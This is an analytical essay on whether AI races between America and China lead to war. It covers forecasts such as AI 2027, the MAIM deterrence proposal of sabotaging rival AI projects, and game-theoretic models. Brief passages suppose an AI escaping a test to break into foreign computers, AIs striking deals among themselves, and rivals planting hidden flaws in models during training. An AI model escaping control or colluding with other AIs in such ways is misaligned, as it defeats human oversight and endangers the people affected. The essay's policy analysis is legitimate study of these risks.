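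MacLeod is less convincing about peace inside the Solar Union, whose citizens say they founded "our peace on our capacity for mutual destruction". Allbery doubts that a large population would put up with constant tests of strength, because most people want predictable rules that let them ignore politics. Yee finds the society more plausible because ageing has stopped and people have had centuries to get used to their system. Deterrence between two governments requires only two sets of leaders to be careful. If each of thirty billion people could destroy the rest, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, we would expect about 30 attempts a year.

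For the plot to work, the peace must have lasted long enough for people to argue about it. One side must also still be able to end it, because otherwise Ellen would have nothing to decide.

### A history with no nuclear crisis

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is a forecast written as a story, with deliberately specific guesses about companies, jobs, robots and culture. In it, American and Chinese cyber forces secretly try to get into each other's critical infrastructure. America probably has the advantage, but each side could do the other great harm.

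Rudolf L does not attribute the two governments' restraint to this mutual danger, so he asserts the restraint without explaining it. He even includes the sort of misjudgement that Fearon thought could lead to war. By 2026 Xi Jinping overestimates China's military AI because his subordinates tell him what he wants to hear.

The mutual danger might not last either. Rudolf L expects AI to make critical software much more secure by writing better code and proving that it works. If one country secured its networks first, it could attack without fearing a similar attack in return. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could repair all the old software in banks and other companies quickly, in which case both countries would remain vulnerable for longer.

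The scenario's best reason to expect peace is that power shifts fairly slowly. AI systems improve themselves from 2028, but they still have to run expensive experiments, and Chinese AI chips are only 12 to 16 months behind American ones in 2026. Many AIs compete, and no single system takes over. Powell's theory suggests that governments can adjust to such gradual changes without fighting.

The pace of change is disputed. One commenter read the scenario as having the robot economy double about once a year for decades, but thought that within a year or two it could be growing as fast as grass, which doubles in a week or less. As with Hanson's cities, the effect of a three-month lead depends on the doubling time. The leader's economy would be about 19% larger than its rival's if both doubled every year, but about 8,000 times larger if both doubled every week. A peaceful history of the 2030s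 is much easier to believe if doubling takes a year.

Another reader asked why the story did not seem to mention nuclear war, suggesting that regimes such as North Korea and Iran would have nothing to lose and might see it as their last chance to stop the United States and China from pulling away. But North Korea's rulers would be risking their own survival, and a nuclear attack would be very unlikely to stop both superpowers from developing AI. A hopeless war would be worse for them than falling behind, bad as that may be, and they could more sensibly threaten war to demand a share of the benefits.

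Rudolf L needed the great powers to keep functioning, because a nuclear war in 2029 would have cut off most of the developments he wanted to explore, from AI-run businesses to the fate of literature. But a forecast of this kind should still give readers a reason to expect that the powers will keep functioning.

### Is this a fair test of fiction?

A story can start from any premise. The contest's entrants could describe new forms of government because they did not have to begin by preventing a world war, and MacLeod could ask how people should treat minds they cannot understand. The Future of Life Institute says that worldbuilding is not prediction, and Aguirre told entrants that nobody would live in the worlds they invented. In its podcast series, the institute also says that the ideas are not its own positions.

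All 144 teams had to leave out major wars, so their entries provide no evidence about how likely such a war is. The institute calls the entries "detailed roadmaps" and hopes that they will inspire real projects, but using them as roadmaps would require knowing how to avoid a major war for two decades, which may be the hardest part. Stories written to warn soldiers call for the same caution, since their purpose means they tend to contain wars.

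Vivid detail makes the mistake easier to make. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about the break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them. A day-by-day account of how an AI war begins, or how the great powers avoid one, can mislead readers in the same way.

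Testing a story's mechanisms is fairer than testing its outcome. A reader can ask whether a fast-changing civilisation could keep a promise without believing in people living on Jupiter. Likewise, governments could use war games to study a question raised by Zweibelson's opening story, about how a nuclear power would react on learning that its rival had just put an AI in charge of all its defences.

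## Superintelligence Strategy: the future that argues for deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper they want governments to act on. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest. He concluded that America should win the race and then offer its rivals terms, but they expect rivals to wreck the leading project before it succeeds. They want to build a stable peace on that expectation, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

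### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country with sole control of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the country lost control of its AI, everyone else would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a country from building superintelligence whether they expect it to keep control of the AI or lose it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, add that promises would not help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close.

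*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other strategies. A hands-off approach to AI would do nothing about terrorists or hostile states. A moratorium would fail unless governments could catch cheats. A secret national project to win a monopoly would not stay secret, and rivals would respond to it much as Katzke and Futerman predicted. The paper instead proposes combining MAIM with efforts to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and with investment in the American AI industry.

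"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotage would be fairly easy. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would put a company behind its competitors.

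A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, if all else failed, bomb the data centres. To keep this escalation from leading to war, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments explain in advance what would provoke each step. It also calls for data centres built far from cities, ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and eventually inspections that use AI to protect commercial secrets.

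*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM partly as a description of the position the AI powers are already in. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a *Time* op-ed by the same authors, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility of sabotage. The op-ed's version is easier to defend, because a government cannot fear sabotage of a superintelligence project if it does not yet think of its AI companies as running one.

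The idea of bombing a data centre is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium that its members would enforce with air strikes if necessary. Under MAIM, states could threaten such strikes without a treaty. Both proposals assume that outsiders can see dangerous progress coming and stop it in time.

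### Preventive attack as an instrument of peace

Under MAIM, a country threatens to attack before its rival finishes building an advanced AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such an attack preemption, although in Fearon's terms it is preventive.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a permanent part of the system. The condition for a preventive attack shows the same reversal. Nuclear peace depends on c, the cost of attacking, being high, while MAIM requires c to be low enough that everyone believes the declining side would attack, so that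 the rising side never gives it a reason to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are mostly unhelpful. They write that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. But the Time op-ed had said that a dangerous project "will provoke retaliation", and it matters which version governments adopt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

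An example with invented numbers shows how serious this is. Suppose holding back is worth 1 to the country deciding whether to race, and a sabotaged project leaves it with 0.8 because it has wasted its investment. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds and W is the value of winning, the country is better off racing when (1 − s)W + 0.8s is more than 1. The last two rows below assume that the saboteur also punishes the country, leaving it with nothing.

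| Value of winning | Value after sabotage | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% |

If the prize is as large as the authors believe, sabotage that only removes the project has to be almost certain to work in order to deter. Adding punishment makes the threat more effective, particularly when the prize is modest, but it brings back the retaliation and escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need.

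Superintelligence Strategy's second answer is that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Small attacks would warn the country that others were prepared to go further. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous research methods. If it protected its data centres and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The last inference is doubtful, because a country with no aggressive plans would also protect its data centres if its rivals had announced preparations to sabotage them.

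### Seeing a dangerous project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of MAIM's reliance on good intelligence. It appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. The article describes four difficulties:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors.
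- A breakthrough could come faster than a government could recognise it and decide what to do.
- At least a dozen American companies develop advanced models, some of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- An agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what the rival has learned. The rival therefore has good reason to keep all spies out, and to spread false information about its progress.

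A government could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. False alarms may be common even if its spies are good. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a dangerous project this year, and that the spies recognise a dangerous project 90% of the time but mistake a harmless one for dangerous 10% of the time. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so about two alarms in three would be false.

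A country might also attack first because it expected its rival to act on a false alarm. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that this could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes war more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would at least give governments a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a race without MAIM would be calm, but it does not fully answer the objection. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel it has to carry out the threat even when its information is poor, whereas without such a policy it could wait for better evidence.

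Sarah Kreps offers a different remedy in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. By her reasoning, sabotage would prolong the uncertainty because it would slow the race. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

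### Agreeing on a line

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes intelligence recursion as a red line. The paper presents sabotage as clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human researchers.

Companies are unlikely to cross such a line in a single step, because they hand over research tasks to AI gradually. Oscar Delaney, in an analysis for IAPS, warns that America could expand its computing power and training runs in small increments, so that China would never see a clear reason to act. David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months or years, and that inspections would allow governments to set an earlier line if necessary.

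They also argue that a line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney's example is that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still makes Russia cautious.

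In both examples, the uncertainty is about the response, since everyone would know that a power grid had failed or that an aircraft had crossed a border. Under MAIM, governments might disagree about whether anything had happened, because the forbidden activity takes place on a company's computers and looks much like the permitted kind. Delaney suggests that China could make its limits clear by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage. That would probably work only if America recognised the attacks as Chinese, so attribution may matter more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow.

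### Breaking a project and keeping it broken

Hendrycks and Khoja base their confidence in sabotage on how exposed AI projects are today. Mazarr is more sceptical, repeating an argument from his earlier commentary with Rehman and Mueller that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

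Delaney suggests that China could use subtler methods, such as inserting hidden flaws into American models during training, or merely claiming to have done so. America might then hesitate to use those models in its armed forces, where it would most need to trust them. At the other extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but the damage would extend well beyond AI.

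Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable. If each attack gained six months, a saboteur would need ten successes in a row to gain five years. If each attack had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Replacing bombed buildings might take much longer than restoring a corrupted training run, which would give the saboteur a reason to choose bombing over hacking.

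*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which takes MAIM seriously as an alternative to a race, warns that AI projects might become highly resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

MAIM works best if data centres stay vulnerable, and "Superintelligence Strategy" advises states not to protect them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But its plan for keeping AI away from terrorists requires companies to guard their models closely. Their defences would have to let Chinese intelligence in but keep out criminals with stolen Chinese hacking tools. Open inspections could ease this conflict, but they require the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

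### Keeping the fight limited

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, called "Threat of Sabotage", and suggests it may come about by default. The regime would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. The paper lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

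The precedents show that governments do sabotage dangerous technology, but they are less reassuring about the consequences. Germany, Iran and North Korea could not threaten their saboteurs as America and China can threaten each other. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea went on to build an arsenal anyway.

Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions goes beyond hacking to include hiring American criminals to blow up data centres, killing leading researchers, and using tactical nuclear weapons. He expects each step to be much less likely than the milder ones before it. Remote data centres would reduce deaths from an attack, but Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either government would start such a fight on the uncertain evidence it is likely to have.

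Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and Hendrycks and Khoja think opinion will change on sabotage too. They expect it to look like self-defence once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They also reject Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's complaint that MAIM is "unilateral and coercive", because they consider the attempt to dominate everyone else the real aggression. Governments may well come to agree, but a country under attack would probably still see its own project as defensive, as America does in *AI 2027*.

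MAIM also works differently for different powers. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. China can offer to slow its own AI project in exchange for American restraint, while Russia has little to offer besides not attacking.

### A one-in-four chance

In his analysis for IAPS, Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three premises and gives his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He treats America as the leader and China as the saboteur.

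1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would no longer be a great power. Chinese spies can follow American progress, but predicting its effects is harder, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

2. China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%). China would have little reason to trust American promises. Delaney mentions that America could build a rule into its AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, together with an instruction to block any successor without the rule, but he doubts that America would tie its own hands like this. On the other hand, China might fear retaliation or hope to keep up by stealing American models.

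3. America backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might agree to slow down as well. But America could move its AI into hidden or underground sites, and its leaders might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But his second premise already includes such a delay, so by his own figures the chance of a delay that long is at least 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China's attacks both cause the delay and persuade America to stop racing.

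The calculation leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which America holds back because it fears sabotage. China would then have no need to attack, and Delaney's second premise would be false. He recognises elsewhere that America might choose not to race for this reason, but his 25% does not include that possibility. Deterrence is hard to count in this way because, when it works, neither the race nor the attack happens.

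Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be good. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Someone more worried about nuclear war, or about sharing the future with the Chinese government, might prefer an American race. A supporter of MAIM should leave data centres open enough for foreign spies, while a supporter of racing should fortify them and promise severe retaliation. Better inspection methods would help either way.

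### Making attacks pointless

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks turning it into weapons and goods will take years. If he is right, power will shift too gradually to give anyone much reason for a preventive attack.

He proposes that America and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants America to gather as much intelligence as it can, keep up in AI research, and prepare its society to withstand AI-driven attacks. He wants it to hide, spread out and protect its AI infrastructure so that a first strike couldn't destroy it. This resembles the secure second strike of the Cold War more closely than MAIM does.

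Mazarr admits that promises alone would not create enough trust. His plan also has a difficulty that mirrors MAIM's. If both countries hide their AI, each will know less about the other's, but Mazarr wants them to know as much as possible. His case depends mainly on gradual progress. He notes that officials in both countries currently seem to expect this, but he accepts that a single major breakthrough could change their minds.

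Other researchers have turned to resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that America prepare to survive the arrival of human-level AI, whoever gets there first, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller had earlier divided the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into making them fail, threatening to punish them, and rewarding restraint. He noted that punishment works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

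Fearon's theory of war explains much of the motive behind MAIM, but he doubts that the motive is justified. In his chapter for the Perry World House and RAND collection, he argues that AI will not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise treats the case for MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. But Mueller points out that a mistaken fear could still lead to an attack.

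### What the formal models assume

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for deterrence but does not model it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would want to sabotage a rival and could do so. They do not estimate the chance of detecting a project, the delay each kind of attack would cause, or the losses if the fight spread. Several researchers have since published models of closely related problems.

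RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race between America and China as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. This supports the claim that sabotage comes naturally, but not the hope that the threat alone will be enough, because both sides carry it out. Later versions of the model add repeated play, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes.

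Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether fear of a disaster would stop a race. Each country can deploy human-level AI or wait. Waiting means that the rival deploys, and a disaster would hurt both countries equally. If the winner takes everything, a country should deploy first when

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of safe AI to the winner, D the harm a disaster does to each country, and I the cost of deployment. The expected harm from disaster appears on both sides and cancels out.

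With π = 0.6, D = 100 and I = 10, deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above about 83. But a country that is sure its rival will deploy should deploy first whenever V is above about 17. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit increases to about 683 while the lower one stays at about 17, so a worse disaster does not discourage the race. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, and a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike.

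The result assumes that a country is certain its rival will deploy. If it thought the chance were only 50%, the size of the disaster (D) would matter again. V would have to exceed 50 before the country should go first, or 350 if D were 1,000.

Sabotage could create this doubt, as Hendrycks and his colleagues hope. The countries in Tan's basic game have only the two choices, but sabotage can be added as a third. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the rival would reduce the expected loss from disaster by 20 if D were 100, and by 200 if D were 1,000. Countries can therefore have a strong reason to sabotage each other even when the danger does not deter them from racing.

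Tan recommends making developers liable for unsafe AI and having the winner share the prize. In the example with D = 100, closing the suicide region would require giving the loser about 44% of the prize. The winner would have to hand over this share after becoming strong enough to refuse, so the commitment problem returns. Tan also discusses a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon where cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Countries in that model choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, which suggests that governments should not wait until it is under way.

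Two other papers examine the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will eventually support MAIM. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which special features of AI chips help verify that nobody is cheating. If victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, the agreement is stable as long as a cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. That figure is consistent with losing being worth nothing, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. By the same calculation, the limit would be 56% if victory were worth twice as much as cooperation, and 11% if it were worth ten times as much.

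*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how often inspectors would have to catch a cheat. If they have 12 months to expose a secret project, a 32% chance of doing so is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require inspectors to detect secret projects about six times as fast. If progress sped up so that they had only three months, even a 32% chance of detection would require them to be four times as fast. Each country also has to find the inspections worthwhile, or it will not join.

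The 68% figure helps explain why supporters of inspections might still want MAIM. A government might trust its rival not to cheat for profit but worry about a leader who miscalculated or was willing to gamble. That government would probably keep the means of sabotage ready in case inspectors found a violation, and its rival would have to decide whether those preparations were defensive.

### A channel for incidents

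The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the following day, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

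An incident channel could prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American AI system escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage. A quick explanation could stop Beijing from responding in kind, if Chinese officials believed it. The channel could also help governments discuss red lines, as both Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM would like. But it would not by itself settle which projects either government would consider worth attacking, or let either one check what the other is building.

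## The scenarios compared, and what a model would add

The table below sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Actors | What restrains them | Is a disarming strike possible? | Does anyone consider preventive attack? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | America, China and their AIs | At first nothing stated, later a deal between the AIs | Left open | Yes, both governments | Asserted, then argued |
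| AI 2027, slowdown ending | America, China and their AIs | At first hope, later a treaty that AI enforces | Left open | Yes, China threatens war | Asserted, then argued |
| Veld's sequel | Three AIs and the governments around them | A bargain over space and a shared successor | Not worked out | Yes, and Iran carries one out | Argued |
| Situational Awareness | America and its allies, China | The loser's wish to negotiate | Yes, with superintelligence | Yes, briefly | Denied, with peace asserted in the meantime |
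| The Age of Em | City-states of emulated minds | Fear of destruction | Not worked out | Not worked out | Argued |
| Drexler's AI services | Whole civilisations, hostile AIs | Defences built in advance | Defences should prevent it | Only against a rival plan | Stipulated, then argued |
| Drexler's late pivot | The great powers | Uncertainty, then defences built under inspection | Not worked out | Yes, as a danger to avoid | Argued |
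| Buterin's reply to AI 2027 | A leading AI, people with weaker AIs | Defences that might make an attack fail | Doubted | Not between governments | Argued |
| Future of Life Institute contest | America, the European Union, China | The contest rules | Not asked | Ruled out | Stipulated |
| Zweibelson's stories | American and Chinese AGIs, Russia | Nothing that lasts | A shield stops all missiles | Yes, and war follows | Denied |
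| The Cassini Division | Humans, post-humans on Jupiter | Mainly defence | Uncertain | Yes, at length | Argued |
| A History of the Future | America, China | Nothing stated | Not asked | No | Asserted |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Mainly America and China | The threat of sabotage | Feared | Yes, it is the threat itself | Argued |

The contest organisers lost little by assuming peace. The assumption matters more in Drexler's first account, where the conclusion depends on the great powers leaving each other alone during the preparations.

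AI 2027 and Situational Awareness differ on treaties and on how a race would end. Both raise the possibility of a preventive attack but stop discussing it at the point where the losing government knows what is coming and still has working missiles. Veld and MacLeod pursue the question further.

Drexler, Buterin and MacLeod rely on defence. A strong enough defence stops irrational attackers as well as rational ones, so the three don't have to explain what an enemy wants or believes. But they need a timetable, because the defence has to be in place before an attack.

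Aschenbrenner and Zweibelson both reject deterrence, for reasons that require different evidence to test. Better sonar data would help test Aschenbrenner's claim but not Zweibelson's claim that an AGI will not tolerate a rival.

### China's choice in numbers

China's position after America refuses its treaty in the race ending of AI 2027 is a good case for applying the condition for a preventive attack. AI 2027 gives none of the inputs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose China expects 30% of the stake if it fights now (p₁ = 0.3) and 5% if it fights later (p₂ = 0.05), and gives the future a weight of 0.9 (δ = 0.9). Peace is then worth 0.1 to China at any cost of war (c) above 0.05, so it should attack when 0.3 − c is more than 0.1, which means when c is below 0.2.

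For example, p₁ is 0.3 if a strike on the American project has a 60% chance of working and China keeps half the stake if it works and nothing if it fails. The next table varies the chance of success and the share China expects from a later war. Each entry in the last three columns is the cost of war below which China gains by attacking.

| Chance that a strike works | p₁ | p₂ = 0.05 | p₂ = 0.15 | p₂ = 0.25 |
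|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Never pays |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A better chance of success raises the limit steadily, but China's later share has a more abrupt effect. With a 60% chance of success, the limit is the same whether that share is 0.05 or 0.2, but above about 0.22, China should not attack however small its losses from the war would be. The effect is abrupt because a poor chance in a later war is worthless if China would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. Chinese leaders would therefore need to know whether they were about to fall slightly or far behind, but they would not need a precise forecast.

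The motive would shrink more smoothly if China were sure of keeping a share without a fight. If America could guarantee China 10% of the later stake, the limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1). A guarantee of about 22% would remove the motive.

The model represents nuclear deterrence through c. Suppose China would lose 0.05 from the strike itself and a further 1, equal to everything at stake, if nuclear war followed. Attacking is then worthwhile only if China puts the chance of nuclear war below 15%. If the loss from nuclear war were three times the stake, the limit would be 5%. China's restraint in AI 2027 might depend entirely on how likely it thinks nuclear war is, but nobody in the story estimates that chance.

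To let readers replace these inputs with better ones, AI 2027 would need to state a few facts:

- How many American sites China would have to disable, and how long OpenBrain would take to recover. DeepCent is three months behind at this point, so a delay of one month would leave China still losing.
- How likely Chinese leaders think America is to answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons.
- Whether enough of China's missiles would survive an American first strike a year later.
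- What Chinese leaders expect from an American victory. Losing Taiwan would be much easier to accept than losing power.
- How soon the opportunity to attack will pass.

A paragraph set in Beijing could cover most of this. It would not need numbers, as long as a reader could tell which of the quantities prevented war.

### RAND on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when competition over AGI might lead to preventive war. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework's four main variables from a later version of the paper: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

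The first three variables correspond closely to p₁, p₂ and c. The fourth adds to the calculation for China, which assumes that America will later take whatever it can. Chinese leaders might be less certain of this. If they saw a one-in-four chance that America would leave them 40% of the stake, and cared only about the average outcome, that chance would be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 10%. A scenario could therefore explain China's restraint by its leaders' opinion of America, without mentioning submarines.

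The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country seems more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This may be surprising, since a country about to fall under a rival's power would seem to have more reason to attack.

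The condition suggests one possible reason. Suppose America alone has AGI and has a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.5 once China catches up. With δ still at 0.9, attacking is worthwhile for America at any cost below 0.6, three times China's limit in the main example. America has less to fear from the future than China does, but its attack is much more likely to work. If the RAND finding is right, the American plan in AI 2027 to bomb Chinese data centres deserves as much attention as China's fears.

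A government cannot learn from such a ranking how low the probability of war is, or how much a given change would alter it. The framework is more useful for identifying remedies. For example, Clark quotes a recommendation to spread AI work across hardened, redundant data centres, which would lower p₁ for an attacker. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the research, adds that uncertainty about AGI could either increase the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

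### Should anyone tell the leaders?

Clark concludes from the RAND work that teaching leaders to take AGI seriously could make war more likely, because preventive attack is most likely when they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. An exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this some support. Participants discussed how the American government should respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

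Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the opposite advice in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. He wants researchers to produce good analysis of the strategic position and spread it, because leaders who don't understand what is happening may hold out for terms they can't get. He grants that ignorance might sometimes lead to a better outcome, but he does not think anyone could rely on that.

A briefing that convinced Chinese leaders that p₂ was close to zero would give them a reason to attack unless it also convinced them that c was high or that a strike would probably fail. Keeping them ignorant would work only until they found out, and by then they might have less time to consider the consequences. Cotton-Barratt's advice is therefore safer, as long as the analysis covers the dangers of attacking as well as those of losing.

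His essay also covers causes of war that a model of two rational governments leaves out. A dictator who expects AI to let him rule without human support has less reason to worry about how unpopular a war would be. National pride could make a reasonable treaty unacceptable. Some disputes may be hard to settle by compromise, such as one between a country that wants nobody to build powerful AI and a country that insists on building it. Partly because of such disputes, and partly because many people value power for its own sake, Cotton-Barratt wants treaties to share power over AI as well as its material benefits.

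He gives one rough calculation. Someone who knew only that AI would disrupt the present nuclear balance might think a tenfold fall in the yearly risk of nuclear war as likely as a tenfold rise. If the risk today were 0.1% a year, it would become either 0.01% or 1%, so the expected risk would be about 0.5%, five times the present one. But he gives no payoffs that would let a reader work out when a particular government would attack. He also sets aside wars that a misaligned AI starts on purpose, the danger that drives most of Veld's plot.

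### A race in which nobody can attack

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), represents how much safety each team will give up to finish first. It does not include the option of attacking a rival.

In a two-team example, each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does no harm. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of skill minus s wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by the other team at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

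Suppose the leader is ahead in skill by Δ and both teams know it. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, or equivalently, if s is more than Δ/e. The highest safety level at which the leader can keep its lead is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the chance falls to 25%.

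In that last case, losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the team that is behind. A real government in that position would think about sabotage, but the teams in the model can only race. Adding an option to attack could also change the leader's behaviour. The leader might slow down to reassure its rival, or hurry to finish before it was attacked. RAND's later game between America and China allows sabotage, and each side sabotages the other.

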